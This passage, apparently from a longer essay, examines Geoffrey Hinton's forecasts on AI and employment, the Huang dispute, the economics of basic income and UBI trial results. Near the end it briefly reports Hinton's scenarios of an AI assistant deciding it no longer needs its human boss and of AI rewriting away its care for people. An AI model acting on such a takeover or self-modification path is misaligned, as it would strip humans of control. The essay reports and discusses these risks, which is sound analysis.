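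Unemployment figures can miss this almost entirely. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the most exposed occupations and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found a similar result in July 2026 using a different measure, based on the tasks people use Claude to automate. He found no relative worsening for exposed workers and wrote that he didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had warned of unemployment as high as 20%.

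But official surveys classify unemployed people by their last job. Graduates who have never had a job aren't counted in any occupation, so these comparisons leave out some of the people a hiring freeze would hurt most. SIEPR separately puts unemployment among recent graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years.

It is harder to say how much of the fall in hiring AI caused. US interest rates began rising in March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and two papers that SIEPR cites found that hiring in exposed occupations started to decline between those two events. Remote work may also have made beginners harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations, and their result held when they left out technology firms and when they adjusted for interest rates and remote work. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation made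 more difference. It halved the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, which had been about 18 percentage points for young workers.

That adjustment may remove too much, since AI could be hurting graduates because it is good at what universities teach. A more serious problem is that the same gap between 2022 and 2024 was about 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. A 2-point gap could be due to chance. The payroll sample has too many large firms and occupations exposed to AI to represent the whole country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect. Brookings calls claims of harm to particular groups of workers premature.

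One result does point towards AI. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help them work. Interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, and it is roughly what one would expect from Hinton's argument about routine work. But Erik Brynjolfsson said in August 2026 that "there is still no sign of economy-wide job destruction," in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). He expects unemployment in 2030 to be within its historical range, although he thinks the harm to people starting their careers is real and growing.

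Goldman Sachs estimated in 2026 that AI was eliminating a net 11,000 jobs a month in the most affected American industries, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. That is 132,000 a year, or less than 0.1% of the roughly 170 million jobs in the American economy.

### His forecast for 2026

Hinton's forecast on CNN on 28 December 2025 was about what AI would be able to do. "We're going to see it having the capabilities to replace many, many jobs," he said, as quoted by Ma (2025) in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better*. He didn't say that employers would replace that many people within the year. The forecast also stayed within the year or two that his fog comparison allowed for the month before, whereas his 2016 forecast looked five to ten years ahead.

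AI did become much more capable in 2026, most obviously in software. Whether it can replace "many, many jobs" depends on what counts as replacing one. McCrory points out that no occupation on the US government's list has people using Claude for all of its tasks. But this is a demanding test, because people may not yet use Claude for everything it can do, and an employer can cut a team from ten to two without automating every task.

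Employers have moved more slowly. In Census data cited by SIEPR, only 5% of firms reported that AI had affected employment, and as many reported gains as losses. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80% of executives said their AI investments had not yet changed headcount or improved productivity. Some companies have blamed AI for layoffs, but SIEPR notes that they may also have wanted to free up cash for AI or lay off people they had hired during the pandemic.

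Hinton told CNN that within a few years AI would do month-long software projects, and that very few people would then be needed for them. Over the year to July 2026, online job postings for American software developers grew faster than postings for other occupations. British postings for developers were 14% higher than in January 2025, with much of the increase in senior roles. The period he gave isn't over, but so far better coding tools have coincided with more demand for experienced programmers.

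### The dispute with Jensen Huang

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has used the radiology forecast to argue that Hinton misunderstands work. "AI automates tasks away, but it doesn't necessarily eliminate jobs," he told an audience of startup founders in San Francisco in July 2026. He argued that a job has a purpose, which remains when some of its tasks disappear. Hospitals have long backlogs of patients, so if AI helps them treat more people, they need more nurses and radiologists. Huang sells the chips that AI runs on, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but he is right about radiologists so far.

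The argument is weaker as a general rule. Answering complaints also has a purpose, but a company can serve it with fewer people. Chicago Booth Review discusses a more careful version by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, who argue in their book *Messy Jobs* that most jobs are bundles of tasks that one person has to perform together. This helps explain why radiologists are still needed, since whoever reads a scan also has to check it against the patient's history, judge how urgent it is and sign the report. Bundling gives less protection to someone who resets passwords all day.

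In September Huang went further, saying of Hinton on a New York Times podcast that "all of his predictions have been wrong". He also dismissed Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity as "not grounded on science". Huang's first claim is too broad, because AI did learn to read many kinds of scan, though later and more narrowly than Hinton expected.

Constantin reports that Hinton replied in the Guardian in October. Hinton said he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. He was talking about AI taking over and didn't discuss employment, so he left Huang's argument about tasks and jobs unanswered.

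He had come closer to answering that argument in June, when the Big Technology interviewer suggested that other jobs might turn out like radiology. Hinton answered, as he had with Bartlett, that it depended on whether demand was elastic. He thought it wasn't for call centres, and that AI would therefore replace all their staff. The interviewer objected that companies using AI for simple requests now let their human agents spend longer on difficult calls, which can be worth more to the business. Longer calls could save some of those jobs, but if AI took four calls out of five and the total number stayed the same, the remaining calls would have to last five times as long to keep everyone employed.

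## Who would gain, and what a basic income would and would not solve

If AI takes over routine office work, as Hinton expects, employers will save a great deal on wages. He thinks the money will go to the companies that sell AI and those that use it. He told Bartlett in June 2025 that a big rise in productivity would make everybody better off in a society that shared things fairly. But he expected that the people AI replaced would be worse off and that the gap between rich and poor would widen, which he said leads to "very nasty societies" (transcript by The Singju Post).

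That September, he told the Financial Times more bluntly that rich people would use AI to replace workers, which would "make a few people much richer and most people poorer". Ma (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*, also quotes his explanation: "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system." But he told Bartlett that "highly regulated capitalism" seems to work best, with rules that let companies make more money only by doing things that are good for people in general.

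If five clerks answer complaints for £30,000 a year each, and one of them can do all the work with a chatbot, the employer saves £120,000 a year in wages. If only one company sells a good enough chatbot, it can charge nearly that much. If several companies sell one, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it, and the employer keeps the rest of the saving unless its own competitors force it to cut prices, in which case its customers gain. The four clerks who lost their jobs share in the saving only if they are customers or shareholders.

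So the "huge rise in profits" that Hinton predicts requires weak competition somewhere along this chain. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. That counts against Hinton's claim that most people would be poorer, though lower prices don't replace a lost salary.

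His comparison with the Industrial Revolution fits his forecast better. The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12% and profits took a growing share of income. Wages caught up after 1840, but sixty years is longer than most working lives. They caught up because factories still needed workers, and Hinton doubts that employers will still need workers once they have AI.

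### Whether the investment can pay off without replacing workers

On 31 October 2025 a Bloomberg TV interviewer asked Hinton whether the investment in AI could pay off without destroying jobs. "I believe that it can't," he said. Ma (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments* that Bloomberg expected Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon to raise their combined capital spending from $360 billion to $420 billion in the next financial year.

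On 18 November 2025, he made the same argument to Sanders at Georgetown about the "roughly trillion dollars" going into data centres and chips. He said companies can charge subscription fees, but a main source of income will be AI that does people's work more cheaply, so "these guys are really betting on AI replacing people". The Hoya, the university's student newspaper, reported the remarks.

It would be hard to cover such sums with subscriptions alone. A subscriber paying $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so raising $420 billion in a year would take 1.75 billion subscribers and leave nothing for electricity or staff.

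But companies can also earn money from AI without using it to replace workers. Alphabet and Meta get most of their revenue from advertising, and AI that chooses adverts better can increase that revenue. A drug company will pay for AI that finds a medicine nobody could find before. Hinton himself expects AI to create "radical new drugs", according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*.

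Employers might also buy AI to make their existing staff more productive. American workers earn about $13 trillion a year in wages and salaries. If AI made them 5% more productive, and employers could sell the extra output at today's prices, that output would be worth at least $650 billion a year. AI companies could bring in $420 billion by charging about two thirds of that. Hinton's own example of doctors fits this pattern, since the AI company gets paid and the doctors keep their jobs.

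So "it can't" is too strong. To defend it, Hinton has to add that demand for most work, unlike demand for medicine, barely grows when the price falls. He had already made that argument, and the size of the investment doesn't strengthen it.

The investment reflects what investors hope for, and they may be wrong. In November 2025, HSBC estimated that OpenAI might need more than $207 billion to support its growth and did not expect it to make a profit before 2030, as Fore reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*. If AI is worse at replacing people than investors hope, the investors will lose money and the workers will keep their jobs. Even if the technology works, fierce competition between AI companies could ruin investors by passing the savings on to everyone else.

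Replacing workers on a huge scale might also leave companies short of customers. The futurist Martin Ford argues that if consumers no longer get money from jobs, they will have to get it some other way. Mureithi (2026) summarises his argument in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, an article for the Basic Income Earth Network, which promotes basic income. The argument isn't conclusive, because the owners could keep up demand by spending their profits on yachts or more data centres. But that spending wouldn't keep supermarkets in business, so even some employers might come to want the government to hand out cash.

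### What he has said about a basic income

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. In May 2024 Hinton told BBC Newsnight that people in Downing Street had consulted him. "I advised them that universal basic income was a good idea", he said, according to the BBC's *We’ll need universal basic income*. His reason was that AI would create wealth, but this wealth would go to the rich and not to the workers AI replaced.

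A year later he was stressing the limits of a basic income. When Bartlett suggested a UBI, Hinton called it "a good start" that "stops people starving". But he said that for many people "their dignity is tied up with their job", and that giving them the same money to sit around would damage it. At the end of the interview he added that unemployed people wouldn't be happy even with a UBI, because they need to feel useful. In September he told the Financial Times that a UBI "won't deal with human dignity".

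Hinton expressed this last reservation in the same answer to Bartlett in which he praised UBI. Fortune presented it as a dismissal of the UBI proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes Hinton sound as though he had changed his mind. He thinks that if AI takes people's jobs, they will need both a UBI and something else.

Hinton's position has a difficulty, though it concerns inequality more than dignity. In 2024 he recommended a UBI because the gains from AI would go to the rich. A payment just large enough to stop people starving would leave most of those gains with the rich. To narrow the gap much, the government would have to pay more or tax the owners heavily, and probably both.

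The Conservative government that consulted Hinton lost office in July 2024. In January 2026 Jason Stockwood, the Labour government's investment minister, told the Financial Times that people in government were talking about some kind of universal basic income, along with retraining, for workers in industries that AI might wipe out. The idea was not official policy.

### What it would cost in Britain

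Britain has about 55 million adults. The gross cost of a UBI is the number of adults, N, times the yearly payment, B. If the government raised all of it from an extra flat tax on wages, the rate would have to be

t = N × B / W

where W is the country's total wages, roughly £1.2 trillion a year. The table uses two payments that Britain already makes, at their 2026–27 rates. The lower is the basic Universal Credit allowance for a single person over 25, which doesn't include help with rent. The higher is the full new state pension.

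| Yearly payment to each adult | Gross cost | Extra tax on wages | Extra tax if total wages fell by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5,100 | £280 billion | 23% | 33% |
| £12,550 | £690 billion | 58% | 82% |

The gross cost overstates how hard a UBI is to afford. The higher payment would replace the state pension, which costs about £150 billion a year. Many people in steady work would also pay back in tax roughly what they received, so the net cost to them and the government would be small. But this depends on many people having steady work. When wages shrink, more people rely on the payment and fewer can pay for it. The last column shows how quickly the tax rate then rises.

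Hinton expects profits to rise as wages fall, so taxing profits is the obvious answer. Suppose a company replaces a call-centre worker on £30,000 a year. The worker cost the company £33,750 including employer's National Insurance, a payroll tax, and the government collected about £8,630 of that in income tax and National Insurance. If the company keeps the whole saving as profit in Britain, corporation tax at 25% brings in about £8,440, nearly as much.

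If the company pays £20,000 of its saving to an American AI supplier, it has only £13,750 of extra profit, and the government collects about £3,440. Unless Britain finds a way to tax the supplier, it loses more than half the revenue and has another person to support. The problem would be smaller for the United States, where the biggest AI companies are based. Even there, existing tax rates would at best replace the revenue lost from wages, and a UBI would need much more.

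In May 2024, TechSpot reports, Altman wondered about a "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of a future model's computing power to use, sell or give away. The income would then come from AI rather than from taxes on work. But if computing power becomes cheap enough to undercut human wages, a share of it might not sell for much.

### What the trials found

Altman also helped to pay for the largest American trial. The research group OpenResearch organised it and recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low incomes in Texas and Illinois. From November 2020, a randomly chosen 1,000 received $1,000 a month for three years, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month as a comparison group. Average household income was about $30,000 before the trial, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%.

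The results, published in July 2024, were mildly disappointing for supporters of a UBI. People who received $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job. They earned about $1,500 a year less from work, a drop equal to an eighth of the payments. They spent most of the extra time on leisure and didn't end up in noticeably better jobs. Their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but these effects then faded.

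In Germany, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen gave 122 people €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021, while the research institute DIW Berlin compared them with about 1,600 people who didn't get the money. The recipients were also aged 21 to 40, but all lived alone and had low to middling incomes. The results, published in April 2025, showed that recipients kept working about 40 hours a week on average, as did the comparison group. They saved more, changed jobs more often and were more satisfied with their lives. A group of 122 is too small to rule out a fall of an hour or so a week, so the German result doesn't really contradict the American one.

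Both trials suggest that most people keep working if you give them a modest income, contrary to what critics of a UBI often predict. This finding is not much help with Hinton's worry, which is about people who want to work and can't find any. The recipients could keep their jobs while receiving the money, so they never had to live on $1,000 a month in a town where everyone else had been laid off too. They also knew the payments would stop after three years, which gave them a good reason not to give up a career.

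The trials were too small to affect wages or rents, and donors paid for them. A national UBI could affect wages and rents, and the government would have to fund it while its tax revenue from wages was falling.

### Purpose without a job

Elon Musk has proposed a "universal high income" for a world where AI does all the work, but he also thinks people might struggle to find meaning in that world, according to Fortune (2026). Some of the best evidence for this worry comes from an experiment by Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh. The researchers gave some refugees simple paid work and others the same money without the work. The work clearly improved mental health, while the money alone did very little. About two thirds of the workers said they would work another week without pay.

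That is close to what Hinton told Bartlett. But the refugees had lost their homes and had almost nothing else to do, so a small job may have meant more to them than it would to a paralegal with friends and hobbies.

Evidence from Germany suggests otherwise. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed unemployed people as they reached retirement. Their days and incomes hardly changed, but they became much more satisfied with their lives. They seem to have minded being unemployed more than not working. Nobody expects a pensioner to have a job, so having none is no longer a failure. Andrew Clark similarly found that unemployment reduced British men's happiness less when more people around them were also out of work.

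If so, mass unemployment might hurt each person's dignity less than losing a job does now, because people would stop treating a job as proof of someone's worth. But attitudes could take a generation or more to change that much. Pensioners can also feel that they have earned their rest, which is harder for a 22-year-old who has never found a job.

Sharing out the remaining work might help in the meantime. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues followed about 70,000 people in Britain and found that one day of paid work a week was enough to give the unemployed most of the mental health benefit of having a job. If people need only eight hours of work a week for their dignity, there could be enough work for many more of them, though they would still need a UBI to live on.

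Hinton's own retirement is an odd example for his argument that many people would still need a job for a sense of worth, even with a basic income. He told Bartlett that he had "done a very bad job" of retiring. He has spent his retirement warning people about AI, and he evidently doesn't need an employer to feel useful, though few people have a Nobel Prize and an audience.

### The chief executive and the baby

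Bartlett asked what people would do in a world where machines were better at everything. If the machines work for us, Hinton said, we get "lots of goods and services for not much effort". His "nice scenario" was a company whose chief executive is "very dumb, probably the son of the former CEO", but has a very smart assistant. The chief executive suggests what the company should do, and she makes it work. He feels great and doesn't understand that he isn't really in control. In the bad scenario, the assistant starts to wonder why she needs him.

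Even the nice scenario fits poorly with what Hinton says about dignity. The chief executive in it is perfectly happy only because he doesn't realise that he contributes almost nothing, whereas people who had lost their jobs to AI would know that AI was doing the work.

By August 2025 Hinton had stopped comparing AI to an assistant. He told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas on 12 August that "we need AI mothers rather than AI assistants", the Las Vegas Review-Journal reports. He has explained that you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother", a line TechCentral quotes in a column criticising the comparison as sexist. He chose the mother comparison because he knows of no other good case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He also uses it in *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, on the Nobel Prize website.

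A baby controls its mother only because she cares what happens to it, so humans could control AI this way only as long as it kept caring about them. In Las Vegas, Hinton argued that AI with maternal instincts wouldn't want to get rid of those instincts, even if it could change its own code. By October 2026 he seemed less sure. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* reports that at a science festival in Tenerife he questioned whether such a drive would survive in systems able to rewrite themselves.

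If it did last, the AI would want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential", according to a slide quoted in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. People would learn and do things for their own sake, since the AI could do all of them better. Chess players have been in a similar position since 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A phone can now beat any human player, and chess is more popular than it was then. But most people who play chess also have another occupation.
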